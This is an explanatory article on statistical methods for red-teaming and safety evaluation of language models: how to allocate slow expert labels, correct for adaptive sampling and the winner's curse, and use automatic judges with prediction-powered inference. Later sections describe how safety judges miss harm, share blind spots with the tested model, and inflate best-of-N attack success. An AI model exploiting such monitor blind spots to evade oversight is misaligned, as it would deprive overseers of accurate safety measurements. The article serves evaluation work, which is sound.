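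Suppose that in the running example each stratum contains one kind of failure and the tester knows the failure rates. The best division of 300 labels depends on how quickly the value of another failure falls as more of the same kind are found. The table applies each formula to the expected number of failures, an approximation that Nguyen and Garnett also use.

| Value of m failures of one kind | Labels in A | Labels in B | Labels in C | Expected failures |
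|---|---|---|---|---|
| m (all count equally) | 0 | 0 | 300 | 120 |
| √m | 6 | 59 | 235 | 100 |
| log(1 + m) | 38 | 127 | 135 | 67 |

Using the square root means finding 20 fewer failures in exchange for a reasonable test of B. Using the logarithm means finding 53 fewer, and there is still only about a one-in-three chance that A produces any failures.

A tester can use the same formulas to fill a batch one prompt at a time, always adding the prompt with the largest expected gain in value. As prompts from one class join the batch, the expected number of failures in that class rises, so another prompt from it adds less value. Nguyen and Garnett use imaginary batches built this way to look ahead to the rest of the budget, but in their experiments they chose one item at a time, and they leave real batches to future work.

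They tested their method on existing datasets with recorded labels. In a drug search with nine classes of target and 500 labels, the version that counted all discoveries equally found 415 active compounds on average, and the logarithmic version found 269. The logarithmic version spread its discoveries much more evenly across the classes. Its score was equivalent to finding about 12 compounds in every class, while the other version's was equivalent to fewer than four. In a search for research papers from nine conferences and journals, favoring variety reduced the total much less. The logarithmic version found 434 papers, compared with 459 for the other version.

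Using a formula seems to matter more than which formula is used. The square-root and logarithm versions each did well when the researchers scored them by the other's formula, but the version that counted everything equally did badly by both.

Whether it is worth having an expert label the hundredth failure depends on how the developer will use it. If the developer only needs to know that a weakness exists, a few confirmed examples are enough. If the developer plans to train the model on the failures, a hundred examples may be useful if they are varied, but probably not if they are paraphrases of each other. Continuing may also be worthwhile when severity varies, because the hundredth failure could be much more dangerous than the first 99. The formulas above don't account for severity unless the tester gives serious failures more weight.

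The answer also depends on what counts as one kind of failure. Nguyen and Garnett assume that every target belongs to exactly one class and that the searcher knows the number of classes in advance, but testers often discover new kinds of failure as they go. If a category is as broad as "biological weapons", its hundredth failure may reveal a new weakness, yet the formula gives it almost no value. Categories that are too narrow make every paraphrase count as a new kind of failure. Asking experts to give a short reason with each failure would let the tester regroup the failures before choosing the next batch.

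## How can a failure rate be computed from prompts that were not chosen evenly?

Under the Neyman division in the running example, the tester labels 90 prompts from A, 136 from B and 74 from C, and should find about 44 failures, or 14.7% of the 300 labels. This is nearly twice the pool's true failure rate of 7.6%. The share is too high, even though every label is correct, because C makes up a quarter of the sample but only a tenth of the pool.

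Weighting each stratum's failure rate by its share of the pool restores the right answer: 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 7.6%. This works when all the prompts in a stratum have the same chance of selection. The *Horvitz–Thompson* estimator, which two statisticians published in 1952, also works when every prompt has its own. It divides each label y by the prompt's selection probability π, then adds up the results and divides by the pool size N:

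estimated failure rate = (1/N) × the sum of y/π over the labelled prompts.

A failing prompt with a 5% selection probability adds 20 to the sum if the tester draws it, which happens one time in 20. On average it adds 1, as it would if the tester labelled the whole pool. The same is true of every failing prompt, so the estimate is right on average. The table applies the formula to the expected number of failures in each stratum.

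| Stratum | Selection probability | Failures among the labels | Each one counts as | Estimated failures in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5% | 0.9 | 66.7 | 60 |
| B | 4.5% | 13.6 | 22.1 | 300 |
| C | 7.4% | 29.6 | 13.5 | 400 |

The total is 760 failures in 10,000 prompts, or 7.6%. One extra failure in A raises the estimate by 0.67 percentage points, about five times as much as one in C.

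### Every prompt needs a chance

The correction requires every prompt in the pool to have a known selection probability above zero. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that if some prompts have no chance of being selected, the estimate will, on average, miss exactly the failures among them. A tester who sends only prompts from C, and weights them correctly, will get an estimate of about 4.0% with any number of labels, because the 360 failures in A and B never enter the sum.

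Many discovery rules break this condition. Simple ranking, upper confidence bounds and the forward-looking rule from the drug searches always take the prompts with the highest scores, so the rest have no chance of being chosen. CART doesn't have a fixed pool, because a language model writes each test in response to earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that the failure rates it finds don't estimate how common failures are in deployment. Thompson sampling does choose at random, so every stratum keeps some chance of being chosen, though it may be tiny. The tester can calculate that chance by simulating the draws many times, and has to record it when the batch goes out.

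Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to repair a rule that always picks the top scorer. The tester can turn the scores into probabilities, so that high-scoring prompts are more likely, but not certain, to be chosen, or can pick at random from the whole pool some of the time. The next table shows the second method for a tester who already knows that C is the worst stratum, assuming that the labels used on random picks are divided among the strata in proportion to their size.

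| Labels spread over the pool | Labels reserved for C | Expected failures found | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 120 | no valid estimate |
| 30 | 270 | 110 | 3.3 |
| 90 | 210 | 91 | 1.9 |
| 150 | 150 | 71 | 1.5 |

The even split in the last row estimates the failure rate as precisely as a simple random sample of 300 and finds three times as many failures.

### When results decide how many labels to take

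The tester can use selection probabilities to correct for choosing some prompts more often than others. A subtler error arises when the tester uses earlier labels to decide how many more to collect.

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.5. The tester takes one label, and takes a second only if the first is a failure. Half the time, the first label is a pass and the estimate is 0. A quarter of the time, both labels are failures and the estimate is 1. In the remaining quarter, the first is a failure and the second is a pass, so the estimate is 0.5. The average estimate is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375, which is below the true rate even though every label was a fair draw.

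The estimate is too low because the rule treats good and bad luck differently. A misleading failure leads to another label, which may correct it, while a misleading pass ends the test. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula for the average error:

bias = −(covariance between the estimate and the number of labels) / (expected number of labels).

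Here the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of labels is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125. If the number of labels hardly depends on the results, the bias is close to zero.

The estimate can also be too high. If the tester labels prompts from stratum B and stops at the first failure, the estimate averages about 26%, although B's true failure rate is 10%. Shin and colleagues proved that rules that take more labels after high results bias the estimate down, while rules that stop sooner after high results bias it up.

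Batches chosen using earlier results have the same problem. Suppose the first batch includes ten prompts from B, and the second includes 50 more if at least one of the ten fails, but none otherwise. The average estimate for B is then 7.1% instead of the true 10%. Weighting the strata doesn't correct this, because the estimate for B is itself biased. Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds cause the same kind of bias, because both request more labels for a stratum after finding failures there.

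### One estimate per batch

The tester can avoid this bias by computing a separate estimate from each batch (survey statisticians call these waves), using the probabilities with which its prompts were selected, and then combining the estimates with weights fixed in advance. Earlier labels may influence the probabilities for the next batch, but once those are set, the batch is an ordinary random sample with known probabilities. Each batch's estimate is therefore right on average whatever the earlier labels showed, and so is the combined estimate.

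In the two-label example, the tester must sometimes take the second label even after a pass, say with probability one in four. The second estimate is then the label divided by the probability of taking it, or zero if the tester doesn't take it. The average of the two estimates is 0.75 in expectation after a failure and 0.25 after a pass, so the overall expectation is 0.5, the correct value. However, the estimate is noisy. If the first label is a pass and the tester then takes a second that is a failure, that failure counts four times, and the estimated failure rate is 200%.

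*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) states that selection probabilities may depend on everything the tester has already seen, but not on the label the tester is about to request.

Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, used this principle in a method for measuring patterns in toxic online comments. After a pilot that uses a tenth of the budget, the method randomly divides the remaining comments into four parts and draws one batch from each. It refits a statistical model before every batch to decide which comments to label, and draws at least a tenth of each batch evenly. In simulated audits that revealed existing crowd labels as if the method were buying them, its 95% intervals contained the true value 94.9% of the time on average. The labelers were not specialists, and no labels arrived late.

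A tester in the running example could split the pool into three random parts, each with about 2,000 prompts from A, 1,000 from B and 333 from C, then take one batch of 100 from each part and average the three estimates. This changes how the tester should fill the batches. The batched version of TS-Neyman gave the second batch only 6 prompts from C, because the first had already covered C well. That plan has a standard error of 1.15 points if the tester pools all the labels, but 1.33 if the tester averages separate estimates from each batch. Using the Neyman division within the second and third batches, with 30 prompts from A, 45 from B and 25 from C, reduces the error of the averaged estimate to 1.16, so the tester can avoid the bias with almost no increase in standard error.

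A confidence interval around such an estimate needs extra theory because later batches depend on earlier ones. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) shows that the estimate still follows a bell curve in large samples if the models that guide the selection improve fast enough. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) uses a similar correction to compare systems when earlier results determine which one to test next.

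### Active testing and the LURE estimator

*Active testing* goes further than strata and gives each prompt its own selection probability, usually based on a surrogate's prediction of how badly the model will do on it. The tester draws prompts one after another without putting any back, so the probabilities change with every draw. Farquhar and colleagues devised an estimator for this situation, the *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE. For M labels from a pool of N prompts,

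LURE = (v₁y₁ + v₂y₂ + … + v_M y_M)/M,

where y_m is the m-th label and its weight is

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1).

Here q_m is the probability that the prompt had of being the m-th one drawn. At that point N − m + 1 prompts remain, so an even draw would give each of them a probability of 1/(N − m + 1), making the last bracket zero and the weight 1. With N = 10,000 and M = 300, a first prompt with five times the even probability gets a weight of 0.22, and one with a fifth of it gets 4.9. "Levelled" means that when every draw is even, all labels get the same weight regardless of their position. A simpler version that Farquhar and colleagues tried first gave early labels more weight than late ones in that case.

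Active testing originally retrained the surrogate as labels arrived, which is impractical for large models or when experts label slowly. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and then left the surrogate unchanged. This suits delayed labels because a tester needs only two batches of labels, a small random one for the examples and a large one for everything else.

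Berrada and colleagues tested this on text classification, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Across four datasets, the median reduction in estimation error was 32% compared with even sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model ten times its size. One combination of surrogate, model and dataset did poorly, which they traced to many wrong labels in the dataset. The labels came from existing datasets, and the score was a continuous measure of the probability the model gave to the right answer rather than a pass or fail.

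With 100 labels, LURE did no better than even sampling on generated answers. Liu and colleagues tried two versions on four question-answering benchmarks, one guided by the surrogate's uncertainty about each word and the other by semantic entropy. They attribute the result to the weights. If the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the main model, that question gets a small selection probability, and therefore a huge weight if it is drawn. A better measure of uncertainty doesn't solve the problem, because the surrogate and the main model still disagree on many questions.

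In the running example, suppose the surrogate gives a prompt one fiftieth of the selection probability it would have under even sampling. If the tester draws that prompt first, its weight is about 49, and a failure on it adds 16 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. Liu and colleagues avoid such extreme weights by grouping prompts into strata and giving every prompt in a stratum the same selection probability. Their result favours strata over individual probabilities, and it is the more relevant one here because expert labels mostly concern generated text.

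Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, point out another weakness of LURE, which is that it can't later revise the weights of early draws, made when the surrogate had learned little. They instead average the surrogate's predictions for every prompt in the pool, and use the labels only to improve the surrogate. The tester can then choose prompts by any rule, including simple ranking, and the method beat LURE on image classification. But nothing cancels out the surrogate's mistakes, so a surrogate that is wrong about A will give a wrong failure rate for the pool. Berrada and colleagues kept LURE because their surrogate was crude.

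### Reporting the worst result found

After a search, the tester wants to report the most extreme result, such as the attack that worked best or the system that failed least. Even with fair samples, the measured rate for that result is usually more extreme than the true rate. This is called the *winner's curse*.

Suppose ten systems each fail on 10% of prompts, and the tester labels 30 random prompts for each. On average, the highest observed failure rate will be 19% and the lowest 2.6%, purely by chance. A developer who picks the system that looks safest would then expect only about a quarter of the failures that will actually occur. Similarly, a red-teamer who tries ten attack styles and reports the success rate of the best one tends to overstate how well it works.

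The simplest solution is to use one set of labels to choose an attack style and another to measure its failure rate. If the tester uses the first two batches to find the worst style and the third to test that style on fresh prompts, the third batch gives a fair estimate. However, this uses a third of the budget to measure one style.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction called SIREN that uses the labels more fully. They study developers who try many prompts or settings on a benchmark and report the best score. The procedure has five steps:

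1. End the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Take a separate set of test items that played no part in the search, and split it at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. Use the scoring part to give each candidate a weight, with higher weights for better scores.
4. Compute the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the held-out part.
5. Repeat with new splits and average the results.

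SIREN computes a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the test items many times and recording how much the result changes. The calculation includes each item's effect on which candidate is chosen and on that candidate's score. In experiments with 11 open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the winning candidate's own score could be too optimistic, and reporting it could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

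SIREN estimates the performance of the whole selection rule, which may differ from that of the single candidate a developer finally picks. The theory also requires the weights to change smoothly with the scores, so it doesn't directly cover a rule that picks the highest-scoring candidate. For an expert panel, the main obstacle is step 4, which needs labels for every candidate on the shortlist.

### Can a fixed plan do just as well?

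Adapting makes the estimate harder to compute, so it is only worth doing if it brings some benefit. Yue proved that it brings none when the tester knows each prompt's probability p of failing, outcomes are independent, every label costs the same and every prompt counts equally. Under these conditions, no unbiased method, adaptive or not, has a lower variance than a fixed plan that selects each prompt with probability proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is Neyman's formula applied to single prompts.

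If the tester knows the probabilities and the outcomes are independent, a label provides no information about any other prompt, so the tester has no reason to change the plan. All the benefit of adapting the plan must therefore come from learning unknown probabilities or from links between prompts, such as paraphrases that fail together.

Both conditions fail in practice, so the proof doesn't rule out adapting, but it does limit how much a tester can gain from it. In the running example, the gain is very small because an equal split is already close to the ideal. In Yue's simulations, the benefit shrank as labels accumulated. Using one batch after the pilot instead of four made the intervals 30% wider with 250 labels, but only 5% wider with 8,000. A typical expert budget is near the lower end, where adapting between batches still helps.

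Tao (2026), in *The minimax value of outcome feedback in budget-constrained adaptive sampling*, distinguishes feedback on whether a request gets an answer from feedback on what the answer is. Tao studies a survey that estimates a single rate through several channels, such as phone and post, with unknown response rates. Attempts that get no answer still cost money. Tao proves that when the channels are interchangeable apart from their unknown response rates, reacting to the answers themselves doesn't reduce the worst-case error.

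Choosing where to send each request after seeing whether earlier ones were answered can help. Suppose a tester can make two requests and has two panels of experts. One panel answers 90% of requests and the other answers 30%, but the tester doesn't know which is which. By Tao's criterion, it is better to wait and see whether the first request gets an answer before choosing a panel for the second. If the response rates are 30% and 10% instead, waiting has no worst-case benefit.

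The result depends on having only one rate to estimate. Under the usual prior, one more answer reduces the expected uncertainty by the same proportion whatever the earlier answers were, so the earlier answers give no reason to prefer one channel over another. When strata have different failure rates, earlier labels do help, because the labels from each stratum show how many more it needs. Tao also gives an example in which the prior links the rate to the response rates, and earlier answers help on average.

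### Confidence intervals and repeated looks

An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the Neyman division in the running example, that is roughly 5.4% to 9.8%. Intervals computed this way are designed to contain the true rate in 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole procedure.

It can do worse when failures are rare. There is a 40% chance that all 90 labels from A are passes. The formula then gives A a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty, even though 90 passes are compatible with a rate of up to 3.3%, which would add 2 percentage points to the pool's rate. The tester should use an exact binomial limit for a stratum with no observed failures. In Yue's simulations with 250 evenly drawn labels, ordinary intervals contained the true value 90% of the time on average and only 59% in the worst case. Some of the estimated quantities depended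 heavily on a few comments that evenly drawn samples rarely included.

Ordinary intervals also assume that the tester checks the results once, after a number of labels fixed in advance. A tester who instead checks after every batch, and stops as soon as the interval excludes some maximum acceptable failure rate, is more likely to reach a wrong conclusion. If the true rate is exactly at the maximum, each check on its own has a 5% chance of wrongly excluding it, but the overall chance is about 11% with three equally spaced checks and about 19% with ten.

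Slow labels help a little here, because they limit how many times a tester can check the results. A tester with three rounds can split the 5% chance of error equally among them and use a 98.3% interval each time, which is 22% wider than an ordinary 95% interval. The chance that any of the three intervals misses the true rate is then at most 5%, provided that each one achieves its stated coverage.

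*Anytime-valid* intervals let the tester check the results as often as they like and stop at any point. Most recent methods treat a test as a series of bets. To test the claim that a stratum's failure rate is at most 10%, the tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim on every label. One suitable bet multiplies the stake by 2.8 after a failure and by 0.8 after a pass. If the failure rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair, and at lower rates it loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, someone who makes only fair or losing bets and never risks more than their current stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times their starting stake.

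If the stake reaches 20, the tester can reject the claim. Four failures in the first ten labels bring it to about 16, and one more failure takes it to 45. To get an interval, the tester bets in the same way against every possible failure rate and keeps the rates not yet rejected. With batches, the tester has to set all the bets for a batch before any of its labels return, which may slow the growth of the stake but doesn't affect validity.

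*CELEUS* (2026) combines such bets with unequal selection probabilities and a surrogate for a fixed pool of prompts. In a simulation where intervals were meant to miss the true value at most 5% of the time, those from an earlier method called Cer-Eval missed it 16.1% of the time, because Cer-Eval used the same labels to form its strata and to compute its interval. CELEUS missed it 2.1% of the time. The paper also notes that an estimate like LURE, which is right on average after a fixed number of labels, can be biased if the tester uses the results to decide when to stop. In that case, the tester should rely on the interval.

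The guarantee requires many more labels than an ordinary interval does. On three public benchmarks with known answers, CELEUS needed between about 3,200 and 5,800 labels for an interval 5 points wide, while a single ordinary interval of that width never needs more than about 1,540 evenly drawn labels. This is partly because CELEUS also accounts for the gap between the pool and the wider population of prompts. Even so, a tester with 300 labels and three rounds will usually do better with three slightly widened ordinary intervals.

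Neyman allocation can also be a poor choice for these methods, according to *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026). The paper studies whether an update has made a model better, worse or neither. A prompt scores 1 if only the new version gets it right, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. If a judge gives a prompt a 99% chance of scoring 1, Neyman allocation gives it a very small selection probability. The method divides the judge's error by that probability, so a score of −1 would cause a huge loss. The tester has to keep every bet small enough to survive that loss, so evidence builds up slowly even if the loss never happens.

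In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, which took one label at a time, Neyman allocation used more labels with a judge that was right 99.9% of the time than with one that was right 93.3% of the time. They instead set a minimum selection probability for each prompt, in proportion to how far its score could fall below the judge's prediction. This method needed fewer labels than the others they tried, both in the simulations and on two question-answering datasets.

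## How can automatic judges help during the wait?

The experts in the running example need six weeks to label 300 responses, but an automatic judge can grade all 10,000 on the first day. The tester can use the judge's verdicts to choose what the experts label next, and to estimate the failure rate more precisely from the same number of expert labels. The judge's mistakes waste labels if the tester uses its verdicts only to choose a batch, but they bias the estimate if the verdicts go into it and expert labels aren't used to correct them.

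Suppose the judge flags 5% of the pool as failures and disagrees with the experts on 5% of responses. If the true failure rate is 7.6%, the judge must have missed failures that make up 3.8% of the pool and wrongly flagged another 1.2%.

| | Experts find a failure | Experts find a pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 380 | 120 | 500 |
| Judge passes it | 380 | 9,120 | 9,500 |
| Total | 760 | 9,240 | 10,000 |

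This judge agrees with the experts 95% of the time but misses half the failures. A judge that passed everything would agree with them 92.4% of the time.

### Choosing what the experts see next

For discovery, the tester would start with the flagged responses. About 76% of them are failures, so labeling 300 of them would find 228, compared with 120 from stratum C. But the 380 failures that the judge missed could never be selected. If the tester instead sends 200 flagged responses and 100 chosen at random from the others, the experts find about 156 failures, and the tester can estimate the failure rate with a standard error of about 1.9 points. The mixed plan without a judge found 91 failures at the same precision.

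For estimation, most labels should go to responses that the judge passed. They make up 95% of the pool and include half the failures, so Neyman allocation gives them about 269 of the 300 labels.

If a second batch has to go out before the first comes back, the judge's verdicts can stand in for the pending labels. Jiang and colleagues had no judge, and found that assuming a pass was the safest single guess. A judge that catches half the failures should do better than that guess.

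*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses a judge to steer testing. The judge grades five responses to each prompt, and a statistical model uses the grades to predict which prompts are likely to fail under heavier sampling. When one of the researchers graded 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels, the judge's labels matched on 80%, and the judge caught 76% of the failures. That is probably accurate enough for choosing which prompts to test further, but not for reporting a failure rate.

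A search guided by a judge also tends to find the judge's mistakes. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and rated only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The responses came from five kinds of attack on four models. One attack, best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. False alarms especially inflated its apparent success, because more attempts give the judge more chances to be wrong. The labellers asked whether the model had complied, not whether its instructions would work, so specialists might have confirmed even fewer failures.

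### Correcting the judge's average

*Prediction-powered inference* combines the judge's verdicts on the whole pool with expert labels on part of it. An *audit* here is an expert label on a response that the judge has already graded. If y is the expert label, f the judge's verdict and π the probability of an audit,

estimated failure rate = the judge's average over the pool + (1/N) × the sum of (y − f)/π over the audited responses.

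The second term estimates how far the judge's average is from the truth. Dividing by π is the Horvitz–Thompson correction again, applied to the judge's errors instead of the labels.

With 300 random audits, the experts find on average 11.4 failures that the judge missed and 3.6 false alarms. The net difference is 7.8 out of 300, or 2.6 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's 5% estimate gives the true failure rate of 7.6%.

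The judge has graded every response in the pool, so its average has no sampling error, and all the uncertainty comes from the correction. Each difference between the expert's label and the judge's grade is 1 for a missed failure, −1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. The variance of the differences is therefore 0.05 − 0.026², or about 0.049, and the standard error is √(0.049/300), or about 1.28 points. Without the judge, the same 300 labels would give a standard error of 1.53 points, and the tester would need about 427 labels to reduce it to 1.28.

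The gain is modest because failures are rare. Using a judge reduces the variance of one label from about the failure rate, here 7.6%, to about the rate at which the judge and the experts disagree, here 5%. If 40% of responses were failures and the judge still disagreed with the experts on 5%, 300 audits would give as precise an estimate as more than 1,400 labels without a judge. If only 1% were failures, the same 5% disagreement would make the variance about five times as large as without a judge.

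*Power tuning* prevents that kind of loss. Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing*, write the tuned estimate as a weighted average:

(1 − λ) × the experts' average + λ × the corrected estimate.

The tester ignores the judge when λ = 0 and uses the full correction when λ = 1. In the running example, the best λ is 0.72, which lowers the standard error to 1.23 points.

The next table divides the judge's errors among the three strata, again with invented numbers. The last three columns give the variance of one label or difference.

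| Stratum | Missed failures | False alarms | No judge | Full correction | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| B | 150 | 40 | 0.090 | 0.062 | 0.058 |
| C | 200 | 20 | 0.240 | 0.188 | 0.167 |

In A, where failures are rarest, using the full correction is worse than using no judge. Over the whole pool, with labels divided by Neyman's rule, the standard error is 1.15 points without the judge, 1.11 with the full correction and 0.97 with the best λ in each stratum. The 0.97 is a best case, because the tester has to estimate λ. About 98 audits would go to A, but the judge would have flagged only one or two of those responses, so it would be safer to take λ for A from earlier tests.

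Mozer and colleagues recommend dividing the labels according to how much the judge's errors vary. In this example, doing so hardly changes the plan, giving 98, 129 and 73 labels instead of the 90, 136 and 74 planned without a judge.

### Auditing where the judge is likely to be wrong

So far, every response in a stratum has had the same chance of an audit. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, instead audit more often where the judge is likely to be wrong. For a fixed pool, the variance of the estimate is

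(1/N²) × the sum of (y − f)² × (1/π − 1) over all responses.

Responses the judge labels correctly add nothing to the sum, however unlikely they are to be audited. The best audit probability for each response is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it. The tester doesn't know the judge's errors in advance, so Zrnic and Candès use the judge's stated uncertainty, or a second model trained to predict the size of those errors. Prediction-powered inference with random audits is the special case in which every response has the same audit probability.

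Their batch version keeps the judge fixed and selects all the audits at once, so it works with slow experts. They report that active inference can save more than 80% of the labels that classical methods need on public opinion, census and protein data. The classical methods don't use predictions, so this figure includes the benefit of having a predictor as well as that of choosing what to label.

Suppose the judge is unsure about 1,000 responses in the running example and sure about the other 9,000. If 400 of its 500 errors are among the unsure ones, the best sampling probabilities are 12% for the unsure responses and 2% for the rest. The table shows the standard error both when the tester is right about this split and when the errors are instead spread evenly over the pool.

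| Audit rule | Unsure | Sure | Errors mostly among the unsure | Errors spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3% | 3% | 1.27 points | 1.27 points |
| By expected error | 12% | 2% | 0.89 points | 1.50 points |
| Average of the two | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0.94 points | 1.35 points |

Targeted auditing does as well as 600 uniform audits when the judge's confidence is a good guide. When it isn't, the tester loses nearly all the benefit of having a judge. Averaging the targeted and uniform rules, which Zrnic and Candès also suggest, keeps most of the gain and limits the loss.

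The damage comes from the judge's confident mistakes on responses that experts are unlikely to audit. Suppose the pool has 1,000 responses and the lowest audit probability, or *audit floor*, is 0.05. If the judge misses a failure at the floor and an expert audits it, that failure gets a weight of 20 and adds 2 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, although it is only 0.1% of the pool. With five such failures, there is a 77% chance that the experts audit none of them. The estimate is then half a percentage point too low, and the tester can't detect the error from the data. If the experts audit at least one, the estimate is at least 1.5 percentage points too high.

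Before relying on a judge's confidence, a tester can check it by auditing some verdicts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends that people review 100 random verdicts and additional borderline ones. The random sample matters because borderline verdicts can't show how often the judge is confident but wrong.

Targeting may bring less in practice than in theory. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran the sequential version of active inference, in which the predictor keeps learning as labels arrive. They found that uniform selection alone gave intervals about as narrow as the equal mix of uniform and uncertainty-based selection that Zrnic and Candès had used, and sometimes slightly narrower. This held on three real datasets (politeness ratings, wine reviews and a post-election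 survey) and one synthetic one.

They also proved that if the selection rule can't use the current item, the best choice is to label at the highest constant rate the budget allows. The proof doesn't cover rules that do, such as those in the table above, so the only evidence against those rules is experimental. In the experiments, both approaches beat uniform selection with a predictor that never changed, which suggests that the gain came mostly from retraining the predictor. A tester could likewise adjust the judge after each batch, using the labels returned so far.

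### Dividing audits among kinds of harm

Testers often want a separate failure rate for each kind of harm, and a judge may be much better at some kinds than at others. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies how to divide human labels among many such tasks. It defines a task's difficulty, A, as the variance that remains after using the AI's predictions with the best λ. The best number of labels for a task is proportional to √(wA/c), where w is the task's importance and c is the cost of a label.

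The difficulties are unknown at first, so the method gives each task a deliberately high estimate and lowers it as labels arrive. The next label goes to the task where it is expected to reduce weighted error the most for its cost. In simulations, the method was as accurate as dividing labels equally among tasks, with up to 22.7% fewer labels. It saved at most 4.5% of labels in a survey that asked more than 2,000 people 68 questions, where a language model had predicted each person's answers.

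The saving was small even though the difficulty of the survey questions varied tenfold, from 0.024 to 0.239. Ye and colleagues got larger gains when they also varied importance and cost, with errors up to 40% lower than with an equal division. A safety tester who cares far more about pathogens than copyright is closer to that case. But the method updates after every label, so a tester with three rounds would get only part of the benefit.

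With 300 audits over 15 categories, each category gets only 20, and the correction for each has a standard error of about 5 points. Ling and colleagues reduce this error by using all the categories to estimate how much the judge's bias varies between them. If it varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, their method moves each category's correction 86% of the way towards the average correction. The remaining uncertainty about the bias is then about 1.9 points instead of 5.

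Ling and colleagues tested the approach on comparisons between language models and on genetic data. It assumes that the biases in all categories come from one distribution, and its intervals are right on average across categories rather than for each one. If the judge is unusually bad at spotting dangerous biology, the method will understate that error.

### Judges that share the tested model's blind spots

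If neither the tested model nor the judge detects that a procedure is dangerous, the model writes it out and the judge passes it with high confidence. A tester who uses the judge's uncertainty to choose which responses experts audit will rarely choose that one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this kind of overlap on general benchmarks with known answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider or family, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The pattern isn't universal. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), a DeepSeek judge was more generous than a Google judge by about the same amount whether or not the answers came from a DeepSeek model.

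In safety grading, a judge can be biased toward missing harm or toward raising false alarms. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 responses. The judge raised about 10 false alarms and missed 26 failures, which the paper describes as subtle forms of harm. The paper's 9.6% miss rate is a share of all responses. Its other figures imply about 195 failures, of which the judge missed roughly 13%. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take audio input, the judge had the opposite bias. Out of 500 responses, it flagged 43 that people considered safe and missed only 3 that they considered unsafe.

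The most worrying result comes from a very small test in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), where one of the three models under test was also the judge. It agreed with the human label on safety risk for 72% of 54 outputs, but missed all 11 that the human had labelled risky. A judge that never reported a risk would have agreed on 80%. One person wrote all the test items and labels, and the result doesn't show whether the judge failed because it was grading itself and its peers.

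Other automatic judges have agreed well with humans. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used a judge from a company whose models were not under test. On 185 responses, the judge and a human agreed about unsafe compliance with a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), judges agreed with three human annotators on 80 examples at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

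A judge that is accurate on one set of responses may not be accurate on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the accuracy of four safety judges changed with the tested model, the attack and the kind of harm, and was often close to chance. It covered only responses that an earlier judge had flagged, so it provides little evidence about failures that judges miss. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Subjects that need an expert panel are probably more like these regulated fields.

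Adding more automatic judges helps less than one might expect because their errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that nine judges carried as much information as about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Those items tested whether statements contradict each other, not safety. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also shared errors with a different kind of automatic judge, and that using stronger models didn't remove the overlap. Because a unanimous pass doesn't prove safety, testers should keep sending some of these passes to experts.

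### Can a judge pick the safest system?

A judge with the same bias towards every system could still rank them correctly, but a judge whose bias differs between systems may not. Suppose a judge checks 10,000 responses from each of two systems and flags 500 from each, and 380 of each 500 flags are correct. It misses another 380 failures by the first system and 230 by the second, so the true failure rates are 7.6% and 6.1%. If the numbers of missed failures were swapped, the first system would be safer, but the judge's counts would be the same.

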